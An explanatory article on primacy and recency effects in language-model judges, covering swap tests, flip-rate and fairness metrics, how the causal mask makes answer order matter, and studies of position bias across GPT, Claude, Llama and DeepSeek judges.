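# Primacy and recency effects in language-model judgements: what is known about the mechanism

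## What are primacy and recency effects, and how does a language model judge?

A primacy effect is a bias in judgement towards whatever comes first, or a tendency to give early material extra weight. A recency effect is the same kind of bias towards whatever comes last. Psychologists described both effects in people long before language models existed, and both also appear when a large language model compares texts, ranks them or picks an option. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

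*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a primacy effect. GPT-4 had to choose the better of two answers, A and B, each about 200 words on business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 had written one and Vicuna-13B the other. With A first, GPT-4 preferred A as the more detailed answer, citing its advice on dress code and language. When the same texts were presented with B first, GPT-4 preferred B as the more detailed answer, citing its advice on forms of address and eye contact.

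In a swap test, a model judges the same pair of texts twice, once in each order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) labels the two orders AB and BA and calls a change in the preferred text between them a position flip. The flip rate is the share of pairs that flip. A flip shows order sensitivity, which covers any change of verdict that follows a change of order. Position bias is a narrower concept, a systematic preference for one position regardless of which text is there. A model can be order-sensitive without having position bias. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. For one DeepSeek model, the reversal changed 16.4% of results, but the party presented first won 53.0% of the time, too close to half to count as a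 systematic preference. The direction of a preference can also vary between studies of the same model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but the second in 91% of the decisive order-driven cases in *BayesJudge* (2026).

People explaining results like the Japan example often confuse three separate claims. The first is that order changes a verdict, which anyone can check by swapping the order. The second is that the architecture gives some positions more influence on the output, which concerns any text these models process, whether or not it ends in a judgement. The third is that a particular part of the network produces the preference. This is much harder to establish, and evidence for either of the first two claims does not settle it.

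### Recall and preference in people

The terms come from research on memory, where they describe how well people recall the items of a list. *Specialized recall procedures* (Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana, 2026) still describes Bennet Murdock's 1962 study as the classic one. Murdock gave 103 psychology students, in six groups, lists of 10 to 40 words, presenting one word every second or every two seconds. The students then recalled as many words as they could, in any order. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, recall was better for the first three or four words (primacy) and for the last eight (recency), with a flat stretch in between. Plotted against position, recall forms the U-shaped serial-position curve.

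The two ends of that curve seem to have different causes. When Glanzer and Cunitz had soldiers count aloud for 30 seconds before recalling a list, the advantage of the last words disappeared but that of the first words remained. The textbook explanation is that the last words were still in a short-term store. Lohnas and colleagues note that recency also appears over long time scales, when people do distracting tasks between the items, and that this counts against the simple two-store account.

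In 1946, Solomon Asch read 34 people a list of words describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. The first group mostly described an able person with some shortcomings, while the second mostly described someone whose problems kept their abilities from showing. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference, since six words are easy to remember. Asch thought that the first words shaped the meaning of the later ones, so that "critical" sounded like a merit after "intelligent" and a fault after "envious". *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019) found a small primacy effect across five experiments with 2,882 people. It also tested whether listeners assume that a speaker puts the most important trait first, and found no support for that.

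Recalling an item better is therefore different from preferring it, and one experiment measured both in the same people. Dreben, Fiske and Hastie (1979), in *The independence of evaluative and item information*, had 80 students read four pieces of information about each of several people. Recall was U-shaped in every condition, but the ratings were not. Students who rated the person after each item gave most weight to the latest one, while students who gave a single rating at the end showed slight primacy. Psychologists later built this dependence on timing into the belief-adjustment model of human judgement. How well students remembered an item had almost no relation to how much it counted in their impression, so, at least in people, we cannot infer a preference curve from a recall curve.

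### What judges do, and what hangs on it

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) divides LLM judging into pairwise, listwise and pointwise forms; multiple choice is a fourth format in which order matters. In pairwise judging, the model gets an instruction and two responses and picks one, or in some versions declares a tie. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function that takes an instruction i and responses r_m and r_n and returns either m or n. Ideally, the model would choose the same text if the two responses were swapped, but it receives them in a single string, so one has to come first.

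In listwise judging, the model ranks a whole set at once. Five candidates can be arranged in 120 different orders, so a single swap can't test them all. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes building the ranking from pairwise verdicts instead, by voting or a tournament, which brings back the two-answer problem in each comparison. Multiple-choice questions usually have a correct option, and each option has both a position in the list and a letter or number. A preference for the letter or number itself is called label bias, and an ordinary multiple-choice test can't separate it from a preference for the position. Guo and Vosoughi (2025), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, advise using two options instead of several where the task allows it.

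In pointwise judging, the model scores one text at a time, say from 1 to 10. No rival comes before or after, so there is no first candidate to favour, though a single long text still has a beginning and an end. Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. *EvoRS* (2026), which is about reward systems for training, describes pairwise comparison as often the more stable choice when candidates differ only slightly, although it uses more resources and is sensitive to order. Order can also affect the verdict most when the quality gap, meaning how much better one candidate is than the other, is small. The gap was small in the Japan case, where both answers cover business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining.

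People use these verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, and increasingly to train them. If a judge favours one slot, a model can move up or down the ranking for reasons unrelated to its answers, unless the benchmark balances the orders. The bias can also get into the training signal. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) built its training data from judges' scores. Three LLM judges scored answers to 2,134 questions about European financial regulation, and the researchers kept the 359 pairs on which all three agreed and at least one judge's scores showed a clear gap. They used those pairs for direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer than the rejected one. They chose pointwise scoring partly to keep position bias out.

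### How the prompt passes through a transformer

The default prompt that Zheng and colleagues use to compare two answers contains instructions, then the user's question, then the first and second answers, each between its own start and end markers. The judge then writes a short explanation and a verdict. The instructions tell the judge to avoid position biases, but all three judges that Zheng and colleagues tested with this prompt still showed strong position bias, so the bias cannot simply be due to a missing instruction.

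Put the Japan question and the order AB into that prompt. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network works on every token separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each adds to it:

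new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual connection carries the old vector past the layer unchanged. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream, and much of the research on mechanism focuses on it because every layer reads from it and writes to it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from internal activations. *Will the Judge Flip?* used one on the residual stream just before the AB verdict to predict whether the BA order would reverse it. Researchers can also intervene through ablation, which switches a component off to see what changes in the output, or activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, for instance from AB into BA, to see whether the verdict changes with them.

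Attention consists of parallel units called attention heads. For the token at position i, a head compares a query vector made from that token with a key vector made from each token j that it can draw on. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and the head uses them to pass to position i a weighted average of those tokens' value vectors, which carry their content. The causal mask lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Models that generate text one token at a time have this mask because they are trained to predict the next token, and the training would be pointless if that token were already available.

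Positional encoding adds information about each token's position, which the comparison of query and key would otherwise lack. The usual kind, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their match depends on the distance between the two tokens. In the Japan prompt, the entire second answer lies between the first answer and the verdict.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) examines which of these components can make order matter. Feed-forward networks, normalisation, and the query, key and value projections all treat a token's vector the same way regardless of the token's position. The causal mask and the positional encoding make order matter. The mask alone can be enough. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found a bias towards the start of the sequence in models with a causal mask and no positional encoding.

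For a judge, the mask has a very concrete consequence:

| Tokens in | Can draw on, in order AB | Can draw on, in order BA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | instructions, question, A so far | instructions, question, all of B, A so far |
| Answer B | instructions, question, all of A, B so far | instructions, question, B so far |
| The verdict | everything before it | everything before it |

In the order AB, the model processes answer A without access to B, so replacing B with any other text would leave the vectors for A unchanged at every layer. The vectors for B can already contain a comparison, because when the model reaches B's advice on business cards, every attention head has access to A's advice on the same subject. When the order is swapped, the roles reverse. In either order, the model can compare the two answers only while processing the second answer or the text after it.

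That asymmetry holds for every pair and every model with a causal mask, but it does not determine which answer the model favours. The second answer might gain because the model processes it with the first as a standard, or lose because it repeats points the first has already made. The model can also draw on both texts in full when it gives its verdict. The mask guarantees only that AB and BA are different computations. Explaining why that difference would favour one slot takes a further argument, part of which concerns the influence profile. This profile describes how strongly the token at each position affects the final output once information has travelled through all the layers, directly or by way of later tokens.

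At the end of the prompt, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. We can read the verdict by comparing the scores of the two verdict tokens, say "A" and "B", at this first position and taking the larger, or by letting the model write and finding the verdict in the text. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that the two methods can disagree, because a judge may start with reasoning instead of a verdict. In that case neither verdict token was about to come next, and the comparison forces a choice that the model had not yet made. On 827 of 924 pairs where this happened, from three small Qwen3 judges, the comparison picked the first slot in both orders. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 uses the first method, computing its main win rate from the probabilities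 of a single output token.

If the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, that text becomes part of its input. Each token of the explanation can depend on both answers and on the explanation so far, and the verdict can depend on all of it. A thinking model writes even more before it answers, in a long chain of reasoning. Writing more gives a judge the chance to correct an early lean towards one answer, but it can also lead the judge to argue for that lean, as GPT-4 seems to have done in its two explanations of the Japan verdicts.

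### Lost in the middle

One well-known position effect in language models concerns finding information, though people often cite it as if it also explained how models judge. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, and varied the position of the relevant document. In a second task, models had to look up the value for a given key in a long list. Some models did the lookup perfectly. Others did best when the relevant material was near the beginning or the end, and worst when it was in the middle. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, compare this pattern with Murdock's curve and treat both as effects of retrieval.

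Tests of 2023 models found the U shape, but later tests did not always reproduce it. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the fact was near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start.

Even where the U-shaped curve holds, it does little to explain the Japan case, because one answer is near the beginning, the other is near the end, and the curve favours both positions. The answers are also short, and GPT-4 evidently had access to both. In the order AB it wrote, correctly, that B left out dress code and language, which it could hardly have done without B's content. Retrieval may well matter when a judge compares two long reports, or twenty candidates in one prompt, because it can't credit a passage it fails to use. For two 200-word answers, we need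 to explain why a model with access to both weighs them differently when their order changes.

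## How is a position effect measured?

A single swap test covers only one pair, so researchers assess a judge by repeating the test over hundreds or thousands of pairs and summarizing the verdicts in a few scores. These scores measure different things, so a judge can do badly on one and well on another.

### From verdicts to scores

In the notation of *Will the Judge Flip?*, c_AB is the judge's choice in the order AB and c_BA its choice in the order BA, so

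flip rate = (pairs with c_AB ≠ c_BA) / (all pairs)

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, report position consistency, which is 1 minus the flip rate. For three or more candidates, they use orderings that put each candidate in each position once, and they count the judge as consistent only if the same candidate wins in every ordering.

Neither score has a direction. To get one, split the flipped pairs into those where the first slot won in both orders (primacy) and those where the second slot did (recency). Shi and colleagues combine the two counts into preference fairness, which runs from −1, when the first slot wins every judgement, to +1, when the second does. Their definition weights each count by its share of the flipped pairs before subtracting, but the weights cancel and leave

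preference fairness = (recency pairs − primacy pairs) / (all pairs)

Repetition stability involves no swap. The judge gets the same prompt several times in the same order:

repetition stability = average over prompts of (count of the most common verdict / number of trials)

Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders, which makes 200 judgements per judge.

| | First judge | Second judge |
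|---|---|---|
| Same text wins in both orders | 75 | 75 |
| First slot wins in both orders | 20 | 12 |
| Second slot wins in both orders | 5 | 13 |
| Flip rate | 25% | 25% |
| Position consistency | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Preference fairness | −0.15 | +0.01 |
| First slot's share of judgements | 57.5% | 49.5% |

Both judges flip on a quarter of the pairs, but only the first favours one position. If its 25 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The bias looks small as a share of all judgements because each of the 75 consistent pairs gives one win to each position. The second judge is sensitive to order but has no position bias. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) points out that a model that ignores order cannot favour a position, so any judge with a position bias must also be sensitive to order.

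Multiple-choice tests allow another measure of position effects. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) defines position bias as a marked change in performance when the correct option, or the document containing the answer, changes position. This measure requires a known correct answer, which many judging tasks lack.

Verdict counts also don't show how large a shift is. A swap that lowers the probability of choosing text A from 51% to 49% flips the most likely verdict, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% leaves the verdict unchanged. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the probabilities of the verdict tokens, which reflect both shifts. These probabilities are less informative once a judge has written out its reasoning. When GPT-4o ranked pairs from RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known preferences,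 the average standard deviation of its verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it.

### A simple model of the verdict

Let d be the quality advantage of the first answer, as the judge assesses it, and b the pull of the first slot, with a negative b for a pull towards the second. The judge picks the first answer when

d + b > 0

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of d and leaves b unchanged. If b = 1 and A is better than B by 3, then d + b is 4 with A first and −2 with B first, so A wins both times. If A is better by only 0.5, the sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the first slot wins both times and the verdict flips. Ties aside, the verdict flips if and only if d is smaller than b in absolute value, because both sums then have the same sign as b. The first slot wins both times when b is positive, and the second slot does when b is negative.

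Judges should therefore flip most often on near-ties, so a flip rate depends on the set of pairs as well as the judge. The four small judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* flipped on 32% to 50% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark for testing judges, but on 17% to 38% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

If b were fixed, every flip would favour the same slot. The first judge in the table had 20 flips one way and 5 the other, so either its b varies from pair to pair or its verdicts are partly random. Statistical versions of the model include this randomness. *DIAL* (2026) traces order terms in paired-comparison models to Davidson and Beaver in 1977, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds an order term to the difference in ability between two models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that researchers can estimate such a term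 because the same two texts appear in both orders, so a constant preference for the first slot shows up as a difference between the orders. A preference for longer answers is harder to isolate, since an answer keeps its length when the order is swapped.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, use the form

P(first answer wins) = σ(γx + β)

Here x is the quality difference, γ the judge's sensitivity to it, β the judge's bias toward the first slot, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With β = 2.2, the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, and about 82% of such pairs flip. With β = 0, it picks either answer with equal probability in each order, so half of such pairs flip even though there is no position effect.

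### What fifteen judges showed

Shi and colleagues' data can be used to test the near-tie prediction. They tested fifteen judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, dating from 2023 and 2024. The judges assessed answers from 30 models to 80 MT-Bench questions in eight tasks, and answers from 10 models to eight questions in each of 14 tasks from DevBench, a benchmark of software design. Each judge compared every answer, in both orders, with a fixed reference answer, which came from Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and from a human on DevBench. This gave 7,040 judgements per judge. The paper reports a total of over 150,000 judgements in its abstract but more than 100,000 in its body. The researchers measured repetition stability on a smaller sample, with three trials per prompt.

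| Judge | MT-Bench: stability | consistency | fairness | DevBench: stability | consistency | fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.93 | 0.84 | −0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | +0.75 |
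| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

Consistency and fairness scores together show how often a judge flips and which slot it favours when it does. Claude 3 Haiku flipped on 77% of DevBench pairs, and its fairness score of +0.75 means that it favoured the second slot in nearly all of them. The preference for one slot also depended on the task. Llama 4 Scout, one of seven further models in the paper's appendix, was nearly balanced on MT-Bench (+0.05) but scored +0.88 on DevBench, where its consistency was 0.12. Its repetition stability there was 0.98, since a judge that almost always picks the second slot will usually give the same answer when a prompt is repeated.

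To test whether near-ties flip most, the researchers measured the quality gap between each candidate and the fixed rival as the distance of the candidate's win rate from 50%. They counted a consistent win as one and a tie or flipped pair as half. For every judge on MT-Bench, consistency was lowest when the win rate was near 50% and rose towards both extremes, as the model predicts.

The measure produces part of that curve. A flipped pair counts as half a win for each side, so flips push the win rate towards 50% and the measured gap towards zero. If half the pairs flip, the win rate must fall between 25% and 75%, however much the answers differ in quality. Quality scores that do not depend on the pairwise verdicts give better support for the near-tie prediction. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which conflicting verdicts became rarer as the gap between two answers' scores grew. *The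 Coin Flip Judge?* also collected pointwise scores, and questions with almost no difference in score often had unstable pairwise verdicts. That study was small, and it mixed order effects with random variation. The near-tie prediction is probably right, but the curve in *Judging the Judges* makes the relation look tighter than the evidence supports.

Length mattered much less. The researchers fitted regressions to both benchmarks together and measured how much the fit worsened when they removed each variable. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rises as a model gets worse. For position consistency, removing the judge's identity raised the AIC by 1,524 and removing the quality gap raised it by 667, while the final model included no measure of length. For preference fairness, removing the average answer length raised the AIC by 15, compared with 230 for the quality gap and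 1,462 for the judge. In the simple model's terms, b differs a great deal between judges, and d differs between pairs. These are correlations over existing answers, though, and nobody lengthened the texts while holding everything else fixed.

Four of the judges also chose among three candidates. Consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of the fall comes from the stricter test, which requires the same candidate to win in three orderings instead of two.

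### Noise and easy questions

Shi and colleagues conclude from the high stability scores that position bias in capable judges is not random variation. GPT-4o's results on MT-Bench clearly support this, because its stability was 1.00 to two decimals, yet it flipped on 24% of pairs when the order was swapped. The evidence is weaker for o1-mini, which also flipped on 24% of pairs but had a stability of 0.90. With three trials and two possible verdicts, two runs of the same prompt disagree at a rate of about 2 × (1 − stability), which is 20% for o1-mini. If both tests used the same temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), much of o1-mini's apparent order sensitivity could be noise.

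The term "flip rate" is also confusing. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* it means the share of 50 repeated trials whose verdict differs from the majority, with the order of the answers randomised between trials. The average for two small OpenAI judges was 13.6%. A judge that always picks the answer shown first and a judge that picks at random would both score close to 50% on this measure.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured noise alone by having four judges on Google's cloud platform judge identical prompts ten times at temperature zero, which should make output repeatable. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of pairs of runs on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 9.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.9% on Arena-Hard, but all of its disagreements came from 12.5% of the comparisons, in which about 40% of pairs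 of runs disagreed. If such comparisons are mostly close calls, as Ayyagari assumes, noise and order effects are concentrated in the same comparisons, where they are hardest to tell apart.

Ayyagari also ran a small test that swapped the order of the answers, using 80 prompts and two judges, and the same model won overall in both orders. The candidates were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, so the difference in quality may have been clear enough to outweigh a position effect. Ayyagari did not run a large swap test on near-ties. The main experiment always showed the reference answer first, so changes in order could not add to the noise estimate, but any constant preference for one position would still affect every reported win rate.

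The remedy is to repeat the original order as well as swapping it. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, repeating the order AB changed none of 100 verdicts for any judge, while switching to BA changed 19 to 47. Those judges ran on the researchers' own machines with deterministic decoding. Where repeats do vary, *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, subtracts one rate from the other:

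order effect = flip rate across different orders − flip rate across repeats of one order

Both rates should come from the same number of runs, because the study counts an item as flipped if any of its runs disagree, and more runs can only raise the rate. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no outcomes, to check whether reordering changes more results than repeated runs on the same items do.

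Easy questions cause the opposite error by hiding a real position bias. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions from five subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, with the answer options in every possible order. Over 24,000 calls at temperature zero, a position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. In the simple model, a question that is easy for the language model has a large d, so a moderate b never changes the answer. Someone who tests only such questions will find almost no flips, whatever the size of b.

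Every frontier model scores above that range on standard MMLU, so Tamba reads a null result on that benchmark as "not measurable, not unbiased". Below the range, the general difficulty of the questions obscured the signal. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises a study of 41 model checkpoints and 12 benchmarks that found the same dependence on difficulty. The flip rate varied with accuracy and uncertainty, while the lean varied with the model's prior preference for particular option symbols. A falling flip rate may therefore mean only that the questions have become easier for the model.

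### Averages that hide a fixed choice

Experimenters often show each text first half the time and average the results, a practice called counterbalancing. If a judge always picks the first text, each text wins exactly half the time, so the average looks like a tie even though the judge's flip rate is 100%.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this happening in tests of models' values. Nine models answered 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a choice between two values, such as candour and care, with no right answer. Every model answered every dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each arrangement of the labels. With P as the share of answers for one side, the researchers computed a common index of how firmly a model commits:

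commitment = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in both arrangements. P was 0.5, the same as for a model with balanced views. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and chose the same side 93% of the time.

Won and colleagues call a dilemma locked if the majority letter is the same in both arrangements. An indifferent model would be locked on some dilemmas by chance. In 20 fair tosses, A and B each have a 0.412 probability of a majority, so the two arrangements agree with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or on about six of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus on 11, both more than chance would readily explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which the researchers leave undetermined.

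They then retested these three models under other conditions. The first column below shows the original setting, in which the models answered through a command-line or agent client. The other columns are for tests that used the provider's programming interface (API) directly, with reasoning off and then on.

| Model | Measure | Original client | API, no reasoning | API, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
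| Claude Opus 4.8 | Commitment | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Locked share | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Commitment | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Locked share | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Commitment | 0.06 | no usable output | 0.63 |
| | Locked share | 1.00 | no usable output | 0.22 |

An auditor using the original client would have reported that Opus and DeepSeek had weak preferences, when on many dilemmas their answers showed only a preference for a letter. For the two Claude models, the whole rise in commitment came with the change of client. Reasoning was off in both conditions, so it cannot explain the rise. Won and colleagues do not treat the later figures as the models' true values either. Commitment and locked share correlated at −0.986 across the nine models, but they give this little weight because a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the commitment index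 by construction. They recommend reporting the locked share beside every average commitment score. Whether a locked model follows the letter or the position is a separate question.

A weaker position preference also distorts averaged results. Counterbalancing cancels the preference, but Liu and colleagues show that the judge still looks less sensitive to quality than it is. For answers close in quality, its estimated sensitivity is about 1 − D² times the true value, where D is the difference between its chances of picking the first and the second of two equally good answers. If it picks the first 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and its estimated sensitivity is about 36% of the true value. On held-out data from 15 judges, the observed loss of sensitivity closely matched this prediction.

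Position effects matter when researchers combine several judges and give more weight to those that better distinguish good answers from bad. A judge that strongly favours one slot can then appear unable to make that distinction. On MT-Bench, a combined ranking that ignored position put claude-v1 first. When the ranking included a position term for each judge, GPT-4 came first, in agreement with human votes.

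## How large are the effects, which way do they run, and do newer models show them?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude-v1 judge pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs and picked whichever answer came first on another 30%. Claude-v1 gave the same verdict on only 24% and picked whichever answer came first on 75%.

Results for later models are much more mixed. Some judges favour the second slot, some favour different slots depending on the material, and swapping the order changes the verdict on anywhere from about 14% to about 90% of pairs.

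### One model, two directions

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a primacy effect for GPT-4o-mini. The model compared pairs of answers to 29 questions in ten categories, from coding to ethics, judging each pair 50 times at temperature 1. The first answer won most of the comparisons on 21 questions. An unbiased judge would produce a split at least that uneven about 2.4% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, the first answer won on 17 questions, which an unbiased judge could easily produce by chance.

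It isn't entirely clear what the 21 majorities measure. The paper counts a majority for "A" as a win for the answer presented first, but it also says that the order changed at random between trials and that Response A was always GPT-4o-mini's own text, while Response B was GPT-4o's. If "A" means the first slot, the majorities show a position bias. If "A" means GPT-4o-mini's text, the random order should have cancelled most of any position effect, and the majorities show that GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer its own writing. The paper lists self-preference as a possible explanation for part of the result.

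*BayesJudge* found a recency effect in the same model. The judges compared two summaries of the same news article, at temperature zero and in both orders, and could declare a tie. The summaries came from SummEval, a 2021 collection in which 16 systems summarise 100 articles. The table gives the number of pairs on which the judge's preference changed with the order.

| Judge | Changed with order | First slot won both times | Second slot won both times | Other changes | Second slot's share of decisive cases |
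|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | 91.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 99.9% |

The judges differ greatly in the size of the effect, which the last column doesn't show. Assuming all three judged the study's main sample of 1,000 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders on 79% of them, GPT-4o-mini on 27% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 7%. *BayesJudge* also estimates a position term for each judge, much like b in the simple model of the verdict. Converted into odds and leaving ties aside, the estimates imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 110 times as often as the first, GPT-4o-mini about 3 times as often and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 1.2 times as often.

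The raw counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggest a small position bias, although the paper describes the model as effectively free of one because the range of plausible values for its position term includes zero. If neither slot had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur about 0.5% of the time. The paper also argues that combining judges with different biases cancels the biases out, but these three judges all lean towards the second slot, so a simple vote among them would keep the lean.

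The two studies disagree on whether GPT-4o-mini favours the first or the second slot. They used different tasks, temperatures and prompts, and the result in *The Coin Flip Judge?* may partly reflect self-preference, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove that the model's position bias reverses. An experiment that found both directions under a single design provides better evidence.

### Good options and poor options

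Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found in *Fragile Preferences* that GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B tended to favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. The models had to pick the stronger of two résumés or the better of two wall colours for a child's room. The researchers sorted the options into four levels of quality. Within each level, they looked for colour pairs in which neither option consistently won, so that position could affect the choice.

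| Model | Colours: favoured the first | Colours: favoured the second | Résumés: favoured the first | Résumés: favoured the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | best two levels | lower two | best level | lower three |
| Claude 3 Haiku | best level | lower three | best level | lower three |
| Llama 3 8B | best three levels | lowest | best two levels | lower two |

In the colour tests at temperature zero, each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time at every level of quality.

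A constant b cannot produce this pattern. Swapping two options reverses the difference in quality between them but leaves their average quality unchanged, and the bias toward the first option seems to depend on that average, being positive for good pairs and negative for poor ones. Yin and colleagues conjecture that the models may compare each option with an implicit standard from their training data, which inflates options above it and penalises those below. They don't see how to extend this explanation to choices among three options.

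The evidence covers few items. Each model judged one pair of colours per level, 50 times in each order at each temperature, and one pair of résumés per profession and level, with varying names attached. The repetitions show that a model treats a particular pair consistently, but not that it treats good and poor options differently in general. However, the direction of the effect changed the same way in all six combinations of model and task, so coincidence seems unlikely. The models are now old, and the result needs repeating on current ones.

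If the pattern holds more widely, it could explain the two results for GPT-4o-mini. The answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were good by the judges' own scores, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the first slot won. The SummEval summaries came from systems built in 2021 or earlier, so a more recent model might well rate them lower, and the second slot won for all three judges. This explanation fits the data but is a guess. Testing it would require pointwise scores for the summaries, or a version of the SummEval test with better summaries.

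Yin and colleagues also asked whether a position effect does any harm. It does when the order of the options overrides a preference the judge has. If the judge has no preference, always taking the first option is no worse than tossing a coin. To separate the two cases, they repeated the comparisons at temperature 1, where the randomness lets a weak preference show in how often the judge picks each option.

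Suppose a model scores option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero it always picks the first option, so each option wins in one of the two orders and the model seems to have no preference between them. With some random variation, B wins more often than A across the two orders, because B leads by 0.3 when B comes first, but A leads by only 0.1 when A comes first.

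In the colour task, every pair appeared to show indifference at temperature zero, but at temperature 1, eight of the twelve pairs showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. The evidence was overwhelming for three of those eight. One résumé was 1.5 times as likely to win as its rival. So a flip can mean that a judge has picked the option it would rate lower, although these results don't show whether people would agree with the rating.

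With three options, the pattern was less regular. GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle colour at the second-lowest level of quality, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83% of the time at the lowest. At the second-highest level, Llama 3 8B split its choices evenly between the first and last colours. A preference for the middle is neither primacy nor recency, and a test with two options could not have found it.

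In the résumé test, order mattered more than gender for all three models. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man and a woman, it picked the candidate in the favoured slot 92.8% of the time, almost the same as the 93.6% for two candidates of the same gender. It picked women 54.8% of the time overall.

### Stricter grading towards the end

Position may also matter when a judge grades one text piece by piece. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, had GPT-5-mini mark 594,690 steps in written solutions to maths problems as sound or unsound, and compared its marks with those of human experts. In the first fifth of a solution, the share of steps that GPT-5-mini marked as sound was 2.7 percentage points higher than the experts' share. In the last fifth, it was 32.2 points lower (59.9% against 92.1%).

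This drift towards strictness differs from the other effects in this section because the judge never chooses between an early step and a late one. It may not be an effect of position, since late steps are also longer and more complex. Steps of more than 200 characters had a gap of about 30 points, nearly as large as the gap for the last fifth. Murugaboopathy and colleagues also attribute the drift to scepticism that builds up as the text gets longer, and to a tendency to confuse the soundness of a step with its closeness to the final answer.

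Complexity probably doesn't explain all of the gap. Among late steps, the gap was widest for restatements, at 43.9 points, compared with 34.4 for computations, and repeating a result is usually simpler than working one out. A judge that became stricter near the final answer would produce that pattern. But telling GPT-5-mini only that it underrated later steps improved its accuracy less than telling it only how strict it was overall. If position were the main cause, one might expect the opposite.

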